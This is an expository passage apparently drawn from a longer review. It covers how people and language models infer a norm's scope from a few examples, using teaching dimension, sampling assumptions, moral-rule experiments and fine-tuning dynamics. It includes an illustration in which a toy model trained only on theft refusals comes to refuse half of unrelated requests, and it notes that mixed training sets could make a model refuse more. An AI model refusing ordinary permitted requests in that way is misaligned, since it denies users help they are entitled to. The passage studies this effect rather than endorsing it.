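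In the filing-cabinet example, after the learner sees one refusal to help with an office theft, its most specific hypothesis is "no help with office theft" and its most general is "no talk of opening locked things". A refusal to help with a car break-in broadens the most specific hypothesis to "no help getting into property without permission". An answer to a locksmith question then narrows the most general hypothesis to the same rule, so the learner is finished.

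In the 1990s, Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns named the number of examples a perfect lesson needs the "teaching dimension". For each concept the learner might consider, there is a smallest set of labeled examples that rules out all the others. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these sets.

Suppose an office pays claims from £20 to £30 without a receipt, in whole pounds, and the clerk knows that the rule covers some unbroken range. Two positive examples, £20 and £30, show that the rule covers everything between them, and two negative examples, £19 and £31, show that it covers nothing else. Four examples are enough however wide the range is. If the rule covers a box in d dimensions, such as amount and days since the trip, the clerk needs two positive examples at opposite corners and one negative example just beyond each of the 2d faces. The total is 2 + 2d, which is 6 for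 two dimensions and 22 for ten.

Norms about requests depend more on yes-or-no features than on amounts. Take the four features from earlier, and suppose the learner knows that the norm works like a checklist, in which each feature must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter. There are 3⁴ = 81 such norms. Four examples single out "do not help with theft", meaning taking something without permission:

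| Request | Office? | Locked? | Permission? | Taking something? | Response under this norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steal papers from a locked office cabinet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Take a laptop from a stranger's unlocked car | No | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Get one's own papers out of one's own locked office cabinet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Help |
| Look inside a colleague's locked office cabinet without asking, and take nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No | Help |

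The two refusals differ in office and lock, so neither can matter. Each answered request is a near miss that changes one feature of the first refusal, which shows that permission and taking both matter. (A developer may well want another norm, about privacy, to cover the last request.)

The lesson works this well because the learner considers only 81 norms. If it considered all 65,536 possible scopes, the teacher would have to label all 16 kinds of request. Near misses are efficient for a learner that already expects norms to have a simple form.

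### What people assume about their examples

Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, whose word-learning experiments are described above, ran a second study in 2007 to test whether who chooses the examples affects how people generalize. Everyone saw one object with a new name. In one group, a teacher who knew the word then pointed out two more. In the other, the learners guessed two more and were told they were right. Both groups ended up with three examples of the same narrow kind, but the teacher's group was more likely to restrict the word to that kind, as strong sampling predicts. The learners who guessed had no reason to think that the word's meaning had influenced the choice of examples.

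The difference was very large, at 1.49 standard deviations for 14 adults and 1.21 for 24 children. But with so few people, the 95% interval for the adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, recruited 1,185 people and repeated the adult experiment five times, four times online and once in person. All five experiments gave a difference in the predicted direction, from 0.17 to 0.71, but only the last two experiments gave statistically reliable results. Pooling these results with the original ones gave an estimate of 0.53 (interval 0.28 to 0.78), about a third of the original adult estimate.

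Lewis and Frank had to exclude many people, including anyone in the guessing group who picked objects of a different kind. The people left in that group may already have leaned towards a narrow meaning, which would make the true effect somewhat larger than the estimate. The effect seems real but too small for a teacher to rely on.

An average can also hide people who reason quite differently. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, treated weak and strong sampling as the two ends of a scale. Their learner thinks each example has a chance θ (theta) of being a genuine draw from the concept and otherwise carries no information beyond its label:

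chance of an example under a hypothesis that contains it = (1 − θ) × 1/(number of all possible cases) + θ × 1/(size of the hypothesis)

Setting θ = 0 gives weak sampling and θ = 1 gives strong sampling. Navarro and colleagues use beer as an example to explain the values in between. Somebody in Australia who tries four local beers, all about 4.5% alcohol, shouldn't conclude that all beer is that strength. Two of them were the same brand and all four came from similar bars, so they amount to only one or two independent draws. Similarly, three refused requests written from one template deserve less weight than three that arose separately.

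Even a skeptical learner of this kind can narrow a norm quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 possible requests and θ is 0.2. After three office thefts, the chance that the norm covers a car break-in is 0.013, close to the 0.008 under strong sampling and far below the 0.67 under weak sampling. This happens because the narrowest norm covers so few requests that drawing one example in five from it is enough to identify it.

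Navarro and colleagues asked 22 students how far a property extended, for example at which temperatures a bacterium could survive, then gave them more positive examples in two steps. Each student made 216 judgments. When the new examples didn't move an edge of the known range, the students' ratings beyond that edge fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Seventeen of the 22 showed some narrowing. The estimates of θ varied widely between students: some didn't narrow at all, and others behaved as if θ were 1. In two of the three scenarios, most students were at or near the weak end.

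In a second experiment, 20 people imagined themselves as explorers. Some read that a local guide had given them good fruit, which suggests strong sampling, and others read that they had gathered the fruit more or less at random. Which story they read made no detectable difference to θ. Navarro and colleagues suspect that the story was too subtle, and an experiment with so few people could have missed a modest effect. Hendrickson and colleagues did find a difference when they told people explicitly that the examples came from a catalogue or from a helpful teacher.

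These results cast some doubt on the theory of pedagogical sampling as a description of learners in general. People who know they are being taught often behave as it predicts. Without a clear signal that they are being taught, many treat additional examples as barely informative, and a teacher who relies on repetition to show where a norm stops will fail with those learners.

### When a counterexample widens the concept

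Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *How do people learn from negative evidence?*, found that a negative example can make a learner less cautious about generalizing. They told 175 students in Leuven, for example, that Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain, and asked how likely other sounds were to do the same. When told only about Mozart, the students gave music of a different kind, such as Nirvana's, a 35% chance on average. When they also learned that the sound of a falling rock does not produce alpha waves, they gave it 54%.

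Kalish and Lawson (2007), in *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation*, had already found that adding a negative example to a positive one can support generalization, in children as well as adults. Voorspoels and colleagues also asked their students to write down a rule to explain the facts. When the falling rock was included, students more often wrote rules about all music and less often wrote rules about Mozart alone. In a second experiment, with 79 students and facts about animals, rules about a whole category such as mammals outnumbered narrower ones by about two to one without a counterexample and by six to one with one.

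Weak sampling can't explain this, because a falling rock rules out only "all sounds" and leaves the relative probabilities of the narrower rules unchanged. If someone first decides to give a negative example and then draws one at random from outside the concept, larger concepts do gain a little, because they leave fewer cases to draw from. But the gain is tiny when most cases lie outside the concept. With 1,000 possible requests, an answered locksmith question would favor the middle norm over the narrowest by only 990 to 950.

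The shift is much bigger when a helpful teacher chooses the counterexample. If only classical music had the effect, Metallica would have been a better counterexample than a falling rock. Choosing the rock suggests that the teacher had no closer counterexample, and so that other music has the effect too.

We can work this out for the filing cabinet. Take the learner who has seen one refused office theft and gives a 0.20 chance that the norm covers car break-ins. The teacher now adds one answered request, which may be about a car break-in, a locksmith or a recipe, as long as the norm does not cover it. One round of the teacher's equation, with α = 1, gives these results:

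| Answered request added | Chance that the norm covers a car break-in, if the request came up at random | The same chance, if a helpful teacher chose the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locksmith question | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Recipe | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The recipe gives no information to a learner who thinks it came up at random. It suggests a broad norm to a learner who assumes the teacher chose it to be informative, because a teacher of "no help with office theft" would often have chosen the car break-in instead. The second learner also raises its probability that the norm covers the locksmith question from 0.04 to 0.11. A developer who adds answers to plainly innocent questions to a set of refusals could therefore teach such a learner to refuse more.

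Voorspoels and colleagues tested this explanation on 200 people online. They told some that participants in an earlier study had judged the negative fact helpful. The others turned over one of 49 face-down cards and found the fact on it, apparently by chance. The negative fact widened generalization in the first group and had no detectable effect in the second. The groups also saw different practice items, chosen to make each story believable, so the wording alone may not explain the result. The result is still good evidence that people's beliefs about the source changed how they interpreted the counterexample.

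A close counterexample, such as Metallica, led people to rule out the broader categories but did not make them more willing to extend the property from Mozart to Bach, perhaps because they were already fairly confident about Bach. Bosch, in *Increasing Diversity of Contrast Examples Decreases Generalization from a Probabilistic Target Set*, varied the diversity of the counterexamples instead of their distance. More varied counterexamples made people less willing to extend a property to new members of a group when only some members had it, whatever people believed about sampling, but variety made no difference when all members had it. So counterexamples may affect generalization differently when the positive examples follow a norm only most of the time than when they follow it without exception.

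### Where the theory stops

All these calculations assume that the teacher knows which hypotheses the learner is considering. Ross and Andreas (2024), in *Toward In-Context Teaching*, use fractions to show what happens when the teacher doesn't. A student who thinks that 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/5 has carried over the rule for adding fractions and needs to see multiplications, especially ones with equal denominators, while a student with the opposite confusion needs to see additions. The best lesson for one is nearly useless for the other, and a teacher can't tell them apart without first seeing some of their answers.

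Ross and Andreas built a program that guesses a student's misconception from the student's mistakes and then picks examples to correct it. With simulated students, it taught faster than programs that kept to one fixed guess. But it chose from a short list of misconceptions that its makers had supplied, and a developer has no such list for a norm. Suppose the learner could also infer the rule "refuse any request that contains the word *break*". Refusing a request about breaking into a car and answering a question about how a locksmith opens a door both fit that rule. These two examples therefore leave the norm's scope unsettled, and the learner's answers won't show this until someone asks a question such as how to break a bad habit.

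A norm's scope may also consist of several separate ranges. The four-example lesson about expense claims assumed an unbroken range. If the office might pay small claims and very large ones without receipts but check everything in the middle, the teacher has to test every gap between examples. Navarro and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, but point out that people who allow for separate regions should narrow their generalizations more slowly, since another region may lie somewhere they haven't looked.

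Labels can also be wrong, and a method that works by elimination can't recover from that. If a reviewer refuses the locksmith question by mistake, the version space shrinks to "no talk of opening locked things". A later, correctly answered locksmith question then eliminates that hypothesis too, leaving none. A probabilistic learner can allow for errors. Suppose it assumes weak sampling and a 5% label error rate. After a refused office theft, a refused car break-in and the mistaken refusal, it gives the broadest norm a probability of 0.95. Two correctly answered locksmith questions then raise the middle norm's probability to 0.90. Allowing for errors also makes every near miss less decisive, because a surprising label might be a mistake.

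Near misses carry a further risk because they lie close to the boundary, where a developer is least sure of the right label. The employee who needs a contract from a sick colleague's locked drawer would be an excellent near miss for the theft norm, but only if the developer had decided what the model should do. A learner couldn't distinguish an arbitrary label from a considered one, and a learner designed to treat its examples as carefully chosen would rely heavily on that label to set the boundary.

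## How do people infer the scope of a rule from a few violations?

People learn most rules of conduct under worse conditions than the volunteers who learned what a "fep" was, because parents rarely tell small children what a moral rule covers. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations in which explicit moral teaching was rare and usually took the form of "no!" or "don't!". A child therefore learns largely from violations. Each scolding gives the child a positive example of what the norm forbids, and the child has to guess which other cases it covers.

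### Doing harm and letting it happen

Adults draw fine moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. Most also think he may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although one person dies and five live in both cases. *Learning Moral Rules* (Lopez, 2018) describes how moral nativists, such as the legal scholar John Mikhail, explain the difference by whether the death is a means of saving the five or only a side effect. They think children get too little evidence to learn such an abstract distinction, so humans probably have an inborn moral faculty, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed for grammar.

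The distinction between causing a harm and letting it happen raises the same problem. Someone who keeps her own promises but doesn't stop a stranger from breaking his has not violated the rule against breaking promises. A broader, utilitarian rule would require her to keep the total number of broken promises low, including other people's. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that learners can arrive at the narrower rule through the size principle, without an inborn moral grammar.

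Suppose a child sees her brother scolded for bringing mud into the kitchen. The rule may be "do not bring mud in", or it may be "do not bring mud in or leave it there". If there are 20 ways to bring mud in and another 20 ways to leave it there, the broader rule covers twice as many cases. If the two rules start out equally likely, the narrower one has a probability of 0.67 after one such scolding, 0.89 after three and 0.97 after five.

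In *Learning social rules* (2016), the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes how Nichols and colleagues showed people sample violations of a rule, in which somebody's action caused an outcome, and then asked about new cases. People extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to cases in which somebody failed to prevent the outcome. They included failures to act only if the sample violations had included some.

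These results fit the size principle, but they also suggest that people may have expected a rule about actions before they saw any violation. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that people inferred the narrower rule from a single violation. In the mud example, a single violation favors that rule by only two to one, though the ratio would be larger if there were many more ways to let an outcome happen than to cause it.

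The calculation also assumes strong sampling, meaning that the scoldings are a random sample of what the rule forbids. But a child may bring in mud every day and rarely come across mud that somebody else left. She would then hear few scoldings for failing to clean up other people's mud, even if the rule covered it. Real children also have other evidence. Lopez points out that adults may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. The milder reaction to not sharing helps show where the rule against upsetting other children gets weaker, which a list of violations can't do.

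### What rules are usually like

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about what a whole class of things is usually like. Someone who has opened many bags of marbles and found only one color in each can draw a blue marble from a new bag and conclude that the rest are blue. They can do this even if they have never seen a blue marble before, because they have learned that marbles in the same bag usually share a color. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules about actions may expect the next rule to be about actions too.

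Ayars and Nichols tested whether people form overhypotheses about rules. They taught one group three "act-based" rules, which prohibited producing an outcome, and another group three "consequence-based" rules, which prohibited allowing one. When both groups then learned a new rule, the consequence-based group was more likely to think it prohibited allowing an outcome. In a second study, three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than one. In a third, people who had seen examples of laws that punished accidents as well as intended acts were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents.

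A small calculation shows how this could work. Imagine a learner whose experience amounts to nine act-based rules and one consequence-based rule, and who expects new rules to follow the same proportions. She then learns some additional consequence-based rules, followed by one violation of a new rule in which somebody caused the outcome. As in the mud example, this violation is twice as likely under the act-based rule:

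| Additional consequence-based rules learned | Chance that the new rule is consequence-based, before any violation | The same chance, after one violation by action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Three | 0.31 | 0.18 |

With no additional rules, the learner is 95% confident after one violation that the new rule is act-based, while a learner with no expectations is 67% confident. This may be why a single example was enough in the earlier experiment. Two learners can also infer different norms from the same example if they have learned different rules before.

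Ayars and Nichols conclude that people's usual preference for act-based rules might come from learning, since most rules they encounter are act-based. Their studies show that experience can shift this preference, but not that experience created it, because an inborn preference could also weaken after a few unusual rules.

### Cases that no rule mentions

A learner who has correctly worked out every rule she was taught still needs a policy for actions those rules don't cover. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) describes two such policies, which philosophers call closure principles. Under natural liberty, people may do anything that no rule forbids. Under residual prohibition, they may do only what some rule allows. A child told "you can't play in the living room" may conclude that she can play in the rest of the house, while a child told "you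 can play in the living room" may conclude that she can play only there.

In 2018, Nichols and Gaus tested whether people infer that actions not mentioned in a set of rules are allowed or forbidden. Adults read a story about mice on a farm with four colored barns and a rule book containing only two rules. When the rules allowed mice into the red and yellow barns, adults inferred that the green barn was off limits. When the rules kept mice out of the red and yellow barns, adults inferred that the green barn was open.

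Stegall and colleagues repeated this with 80 adults and gave 40 more a rule book that required mice to visit the two barns. Mikhail and Nichols, who disagree about where moral rules come from, both worked on the study. The table gives average ratings of the green barn on a scale from 1 (no) to 6 (yes):

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | May a mouse visit the green barn? | Is the green barn forbidden? | Must a mouse visit it? |
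| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mice may visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

Permissions and prohibitions had almost opposite effects. After reading about duties, adults leaned towards treating the green barn as open, though their rating of 4.02 was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5. No set of rules led them to infer a new duty. People sometimes recognize unstated duties, such as helping a stranger, so they must have some other way of arriving at them.

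The researchers had also tested 103 of a planned 120 children aged four to six. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said the green barn was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. After two duties, 23 of 33 said it was not okay, whereas adults had leaned toward saying it was okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may be wary of doing anything they have not explicitly been told to do.

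In *Rational rules*, Nichols (2021) says he thinks people can learn parts of morality by general statistical reasoning, including natural liberty, the principle that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. He and Gaus explained this by pedagogical sampling, in which the learner assumes that a helpful teacher chose the rules. If a farm has 20 barns and mice may enter 18 of them, the teacher can convey this with two prohibitions or 18 permissions. A short list of prohibitions therefore suggests that most things are allowed, and a short list of permissions suggests that most things are forbidden.

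This reasoning depends heavily on the list being complete. People read in the story that the book had only two rules, but a set of training examples is seldom labeled as complete. Many sets also mix prohibitions with permissions, and then the form of the list is little help in judging the cases it leaves out.

### Whom the rule binds

A rule's scope includes which people it covers as well as which actions. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. According to an anthropologist's account from 1972, the Mbuti people of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. Some psychologists attribute such limits to a tribal bias that leads people to assume, from an early age, that each group has its own rules. Partington and colleagues tested whether people could instead infer the limits from the evidence.

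In one study, 480 adults saw an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants, in most cases divided into "Hibbles" and "Glerks". About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labeled four ribbon wearers, all from one group, as breaking a rule. The adults judged whether other ribbon wearers were breaking it too. They later did the same task with hats.

The experimenters varied the size of the violators' group. If the rule applied to everyone and the four violators were a random sample, the chance that all four came from that group would be 1 in 625 if it made up a fifth of the island's population, and 41% if it made up four fifths. A learner following the size principle should therefore be much more confident that the rule is limited to one group when that group is small.

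| Violators' group as a share of the island | Predicted chance that the rule binds other groups, with equal priors | How often adults applied it to another group | Prior odds for a universal rule needed to match the adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 71% | 2 to 1 |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, and a tribal bias would not explain why group size mattered. But adults applied the rule to outsiders much more often than predicted. Partington and colleagues interpret this as a prior in favor of universal rules. A single prior can't account for all the answers, though, because the odds it would need range from 2 to 1 to 243 to 1 (last column). More likely, many adults treated the four violators as weaker evidence than four independent draws, as some of Navarro's students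 did with repeated examples. The comparison also assumes that people who think a universal rule is 28% likely will say yes 28% of the time, which may not be true.

The experimenters gave the same task to 120 children, using only the 20% and 80% islands. Children aged seven and eight applied the rule to everyone in 24% of usable trials when the violators came from the small group and 55% when they came from the large one. For children aged five and six, the figures were 62% and 58%. When asked to state the rule, children of all ages gave answers that varied somewhat with group size, but the younger ones mostly judged that a new rule applied to everyone.

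Ribbons and hats are harmless, and people may bring different expectations to rules about harm. Partington and colleagues cite earlier evidence that children apply moral rules across groups but confine conventions to the group that has them. Agreement between people may be another clue to a rule's scope. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use consensus to infer whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to some group. Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with the seasons. An Australian child may think that July is a winter month everywhere until she hears people in films call it summer. She can explain the disagreement by concluding that she and they are each right about their own part of the world.

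### How much of morality can this explain?

Mikhail doubts that statistical learning explains much of how people infer a rule's scope. In the mud example, the child already knew the difference between bringing mud in and leaving it there, and only had to decide which of two rules applied. Mikhail objects that Nichols takes for granted the concepts of agent, intention, cause and wrong, as well as the list of candidate rules. Nichols admits that his theory does not explain how people acquire these concepts. The experiments can't explain this either, because most participants were adults who had already learned thousands of rules, and the short tasks left them few sensible rules to choose between.

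Mikhail also argues that Nichols shows only that children could learn moral rules statistically, not that they do. Nativists usually claim that such learning is improbable, not impossible. Lopez, arguing for the learning account, claims only that children may get enough evidence, and writes that researchers still need to compare the learning and nativist explanations.

Nativism predicts that people will find some rules unnaturally hard to learn. To test this, experimenters have used rules that prohibit letting something happen but not doing it deliberately, called "Wilde rules" after a quotation often attributed to Oscar Wilde. People were biased against these rules, and the bias modestly affected learning when they saw only violations. The effect on learning was no longer statistically reliable when the evidence drew their attention to the range of possible violations. This counts against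 a strict inborn limit, at least in adults, but a weaker inborn preference remains possible.

For teaching real norms, Mikhail's most serious objection is that the rules in these experiments are too simple. Ordinary morality and law include self-defense, duress, honest mistakes, the duty to rescue and the ban on unreasonable risks. To recognize negligence, a learner has to compare what somebody did with what a careful person would have done. The size principle can favor a negligence rule only if the learner has already thought of that rule. The later experiments also used simple rules, about barns, ribbons and hats, so they don't answer this objection.

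May is more sympathetic to Nichols but has a related worry. Many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. These cases don't refute Nichols, who can explain a broad rule if the learner has seen people condemned for such things. But they are common, and May wants a theory that explains broad rules as fully as narrow ones. He also thinks people learn many exceptions partly from experience, for example by noticing that nobody gets punished for a white lie and that being told one hardly hurts.

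Adults also revise norms without seeing any new violations. May's example is the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people across age groups and religious denominations. He thinks many people already loved a relative or friend who later came out, and then realized that they could not consistently accept that person's relationship while condemning others like it. This reasoning starts from a conflict between a person's own judgments rather than from a sample of other people's judgments, as the size principle does.

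Baron thinks it makes perfect sense to infer a narrow scope when a rule is arbitrary, and often when it is a law. But people can also ask what a rule is for, and change its scope where the rule serves that purpose badly. If the kitchen rule exists to keep the floor clean, a child who steps over the mud defeats its purpose almost as much as the child who brought it in, but not if the rule exists to make children responsible for their own mess. The scoldings are the same in both cases, so the child needs to find out why her parents care about the mud.

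## Do language models generalize as these theories predict?

People who infer a rule from a few violations already know many other rules. A language model starts with what it learned in pretraining. A developer can then put examples in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, or fine-tune the model on them. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and the two methods produce rather different generalizations.

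### The number game in a prompt

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave Tenenbaum's number game to o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. For each of 255 sets of one to four example numbers, they asked the model about every number from 1 to 100 and averaged its yes-or-no answers over ten runs. They compared the results with people's answers from an earlier experiment and with the Bayesian model's predictions.

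Given one example, such as 43, o1-mini accepted almost only that number, while people also accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a property with the example. With three examples, both people and o1-mini followed recognizable rules. With four, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model's predictions about as closely as people's did.

To find the source of the difference, Bazigaran and Sohn changed parts of the Bayesian model and measured how far each version's predictions were from the answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1:

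| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, with the preference for rules fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the hypothesis that makes the examples most likely, and ignores priors | 0.66 | 0.42 |

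The last version fits o1-mini best and people worst. It always picks the smallest hypothesis that contains the examples. It applies the size principle without the priors and averaging that make people generalize more broadly. After 43, "only the number 43" gives the example a probability of 1, while "prime numbers" gives it 1/25, so this version accepts only 43. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the smallest hypothesis that fits is "multiples of ten", which people choose too. This explains why o1-mini barely generalized from one example but nearly matched people after four.

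The table gives less support to the size principle as an account of people. Removing it from the standard model slightly improved the fit, from 0.36 to 0.33, whereas removing it in Tenenbaum's original experiment made the fit worse. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) used AI agents to search for better models of the same large set of human answers. One model it analyzes treats each example as weaker evidence than an ideal Bayesian learner would. A language model that narrows a concept less than the theory predicts may therefore be closer to people than it first appears.

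Most other models of that period generalized too broadly, the opposite of o1-mini's error. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, tested five models on the number game and on a version with cities, in which Austin, Dallas and Houston might be examples of Texan cities or of American ones. With a plain question, the models accepted far too many items. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 85% of the numbers, while people accepted 24%. More examples mostly did not bring the models' answers closer to the smallest hypothesis, though OpenAI's GPT-4o improved a little with three or four.

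One of the sets Padmanabhan and colleagues used was 93, 43, 83 and 53. All four numbers are odd and end in 3. There are 50 odd numbers up to 100 and 10 that end in 3, so the size principle favors "ends in 3" over "odd" by 5⁴ = 625 to 1. People strongly favored "ends in 3", but GPT-4o did not. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o favored it too, and its answers across the whole number game became close to people's. GPT-4o could already identify such properties almost perfectly when asked about them, but it apparently didn't use them to compare hypotheses until the prompt listed them. Listing the properties helped the smaller models less consistently.

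*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in GPT-4. The model matched people on most tests of whether a property of some animals extends to others. The exception was a case where more examples should make a learner more cautious. People are less willing to conclude that all animals have a property after hearing that brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears have it than after hearing only that brown bears do, but GPT-4 did not reproduce this effect.

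All these models are old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with about 93% for a second group of people. Larger models did better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics or coding.

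One of the trials came from the number game. Given 15, 39 and 35, only 18% of people thought that 41 was likely to belong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all accepted it in all ten runs, because 41 is odd like the others. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models commit to the first compact rule that fits, while people hedge between rules and closeness. But Wu and colleagues picked this trial as an example of severe disagreement, and 18% was only two people out of eleven. Since 41 is just two above the largest example, a learner that relied on closeness might well have accepted it too. The trial shows that the models answered uniformly, but not whether recent models narrow a concept as examples accumulate.

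### What models expect before they see the examples

A Bayesian learner needs a prior, and language models seem to have something like one. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) tested whether models learn simple concepts more easily. They invented a word, "bnik", and showed a model 20 labeled examples, half positive and half negative. In a negative example, Alice might have 3 of 10 apples and be labeled as not having bnik of the apples. The model then had to label a new case.

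The study measured a concept's complexity by the number of operations in its shortest definition. "Fewer than 5" needs one, while "between 5 and 10" needs three: two comparisons and an "and". As the number of operations rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Alibaba's larger Qwen2-72B. Guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy fell with complexity in all four models tested, although the trend for Qwen2-72B was just short of statistical significance.

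This resembles the way people learn, and it could matter for norms with exceptions. "Refuse to help with theft" is simpler than "refuse to help with theft unless the owner has agreed or someone's life is in danger". But the experiment measured only how often models were right, so it doesn't show whether they do worse on complex concepts because they settle on a simpler rule that nearly fits or because they make more scattered mistakes.

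The prior may also be a fixed weighting of features, rather than the lists of hypotheses in the Bayesian theory. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small models four members of a familiar category, such as birds or sports, and examined how the first three words changed the models' internal representation of the last. They could predict much of this change in two steps. The first averages the representations of the four words taken separately. The second strengthens some features of that average and weakens others, in the same way for every category. For example, it might give more weight to being a bird than to having a vowel as the second letter.

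For new sets of words from known categories, this simple recipe reached more than 80% of the best score possible for any method that ignores word order, at most stages of processing. A more flexible method that could adjust the features differently for each set did no better. So these models may have learned in pretraining which features usually matter when things appear together, and may not compare candidate concepts one by one. Word order also strongly affected the representations, although it makes no difference in the Bayesian calculations. Lepori and colleagues always used four examples, so their results don't show whether the recipe narrows a concept when there are more. Averaging alone would not, since thirty near-identical office thefts have almost the same average as three.

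Models also have expectations about rules of conduct. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) compared people's and models' judgments of whether somebody had broken a stated rule. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs so that noisy pets won't disturb its customers. A blind man's guide dog breaks the wording of the rule but not its purpose, and a squawking parrot does the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected people's and models' judgments. This was also true of stories written after the models' training data ended, so the models were not simply repeating published answers. A model can thus have a fairly human idea of what a rule is for, but fine-tuning on examples doesn't necessarily make use of it.

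### Why fine-tuning resembles weak sampling

Under strong sampling, a learner considers how likely the examples would be to come up if a given norm were the right one. Fine-tuning on demonstrations usually leaves this out, because the loss depends only on the probability of the response given the request, and the model never has to predict the request itself. For example, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) computed the loss on responses alone in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on three examples of refusing to help with office theft. All three hypotheses from the filing-cabinet example predict these refusals perfectly, so they have the same loss, and extra positive examples don't push the model toward a narrower norm.

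Weak sampling is only an analogy, however, because fine-tuning doesn't weigh hypotheses. It makes many small changes to the weights, and these can widen the boundary. Imagine a tiny model with two adjustable numbers: a general tendency to refuse, and an addition that applies only to office thefts. Their sum gives a score, and the chance of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training on refused office thefts raises both numbers by the same amount, since both contribute equally to the score:

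| | Before training | After training | After more training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General tendency to refuse | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Addition for office thefts | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Chance of refusing an office theft** | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| **Chance of refusing any other request** | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The developer trained this model only on office thefts, and it now refuses half of all other requests. More training makes this worse. Adding examples of answered requests from outside the office would lower the general tendency to refuse and leave the office addition to produce the refusals. A real model has billions of weights and can distinguish requests in far more ways, so its refusals need not spread nearly this far.

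The psychologists Anne Hsu and Thomas Griffiths studied the same contrast in language learning. Children hear "the rabbit disappeared" but never "I disappeared the rabbit", and they eventually conclude that the second is wrong, though adults rarely correct them. A generative learner can treat the absence of a sentence as evidence against it because it models the process that produces sentences, whereas a discriminative learner can't use that evidence because it only learns to label the sentences it gets as right or wrong.

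Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, invented a language with four verbs and three word orders. In the training data, one verb appeared 18 times in the first order, always correct, and 6 times in the third, always incorrect, but never in the second. A generative Bayesian model classified the missing combination as ungrammatical. A discriminative model, a logistic regression much like the tiny refusal model above, classified it as grammatical because it had learned that this verb was usually correct and that the second order was usually correct.

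They then taught the language to 22 people. One group heard an adult who always spoke correctly and a child who never did. The other group guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then learned the answer. Both groups saw the same sentences with the same labels. People in the first group overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, while most in the second accepted it. The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.007). A later paper, *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, also found that adults treat a sentence's absence as evidence that it is ungrammatical only when the way the sentences were generated justifies it.

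Neither experiment involved language models, so applying the results to fine-tuning is an inference. Pretraining is generative, because the model learns to predict all of the text, including what people tend to ask. Fine-tuning on responses is closer to Hsu and Griffiths's second condition. If the inference is right, a model fine-tuned on a set of refusals may learn little from the absence of car break-ins, even if it would treat that absence as evidence when reading the same set in a prompt.

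### When a narrow lesson spreads

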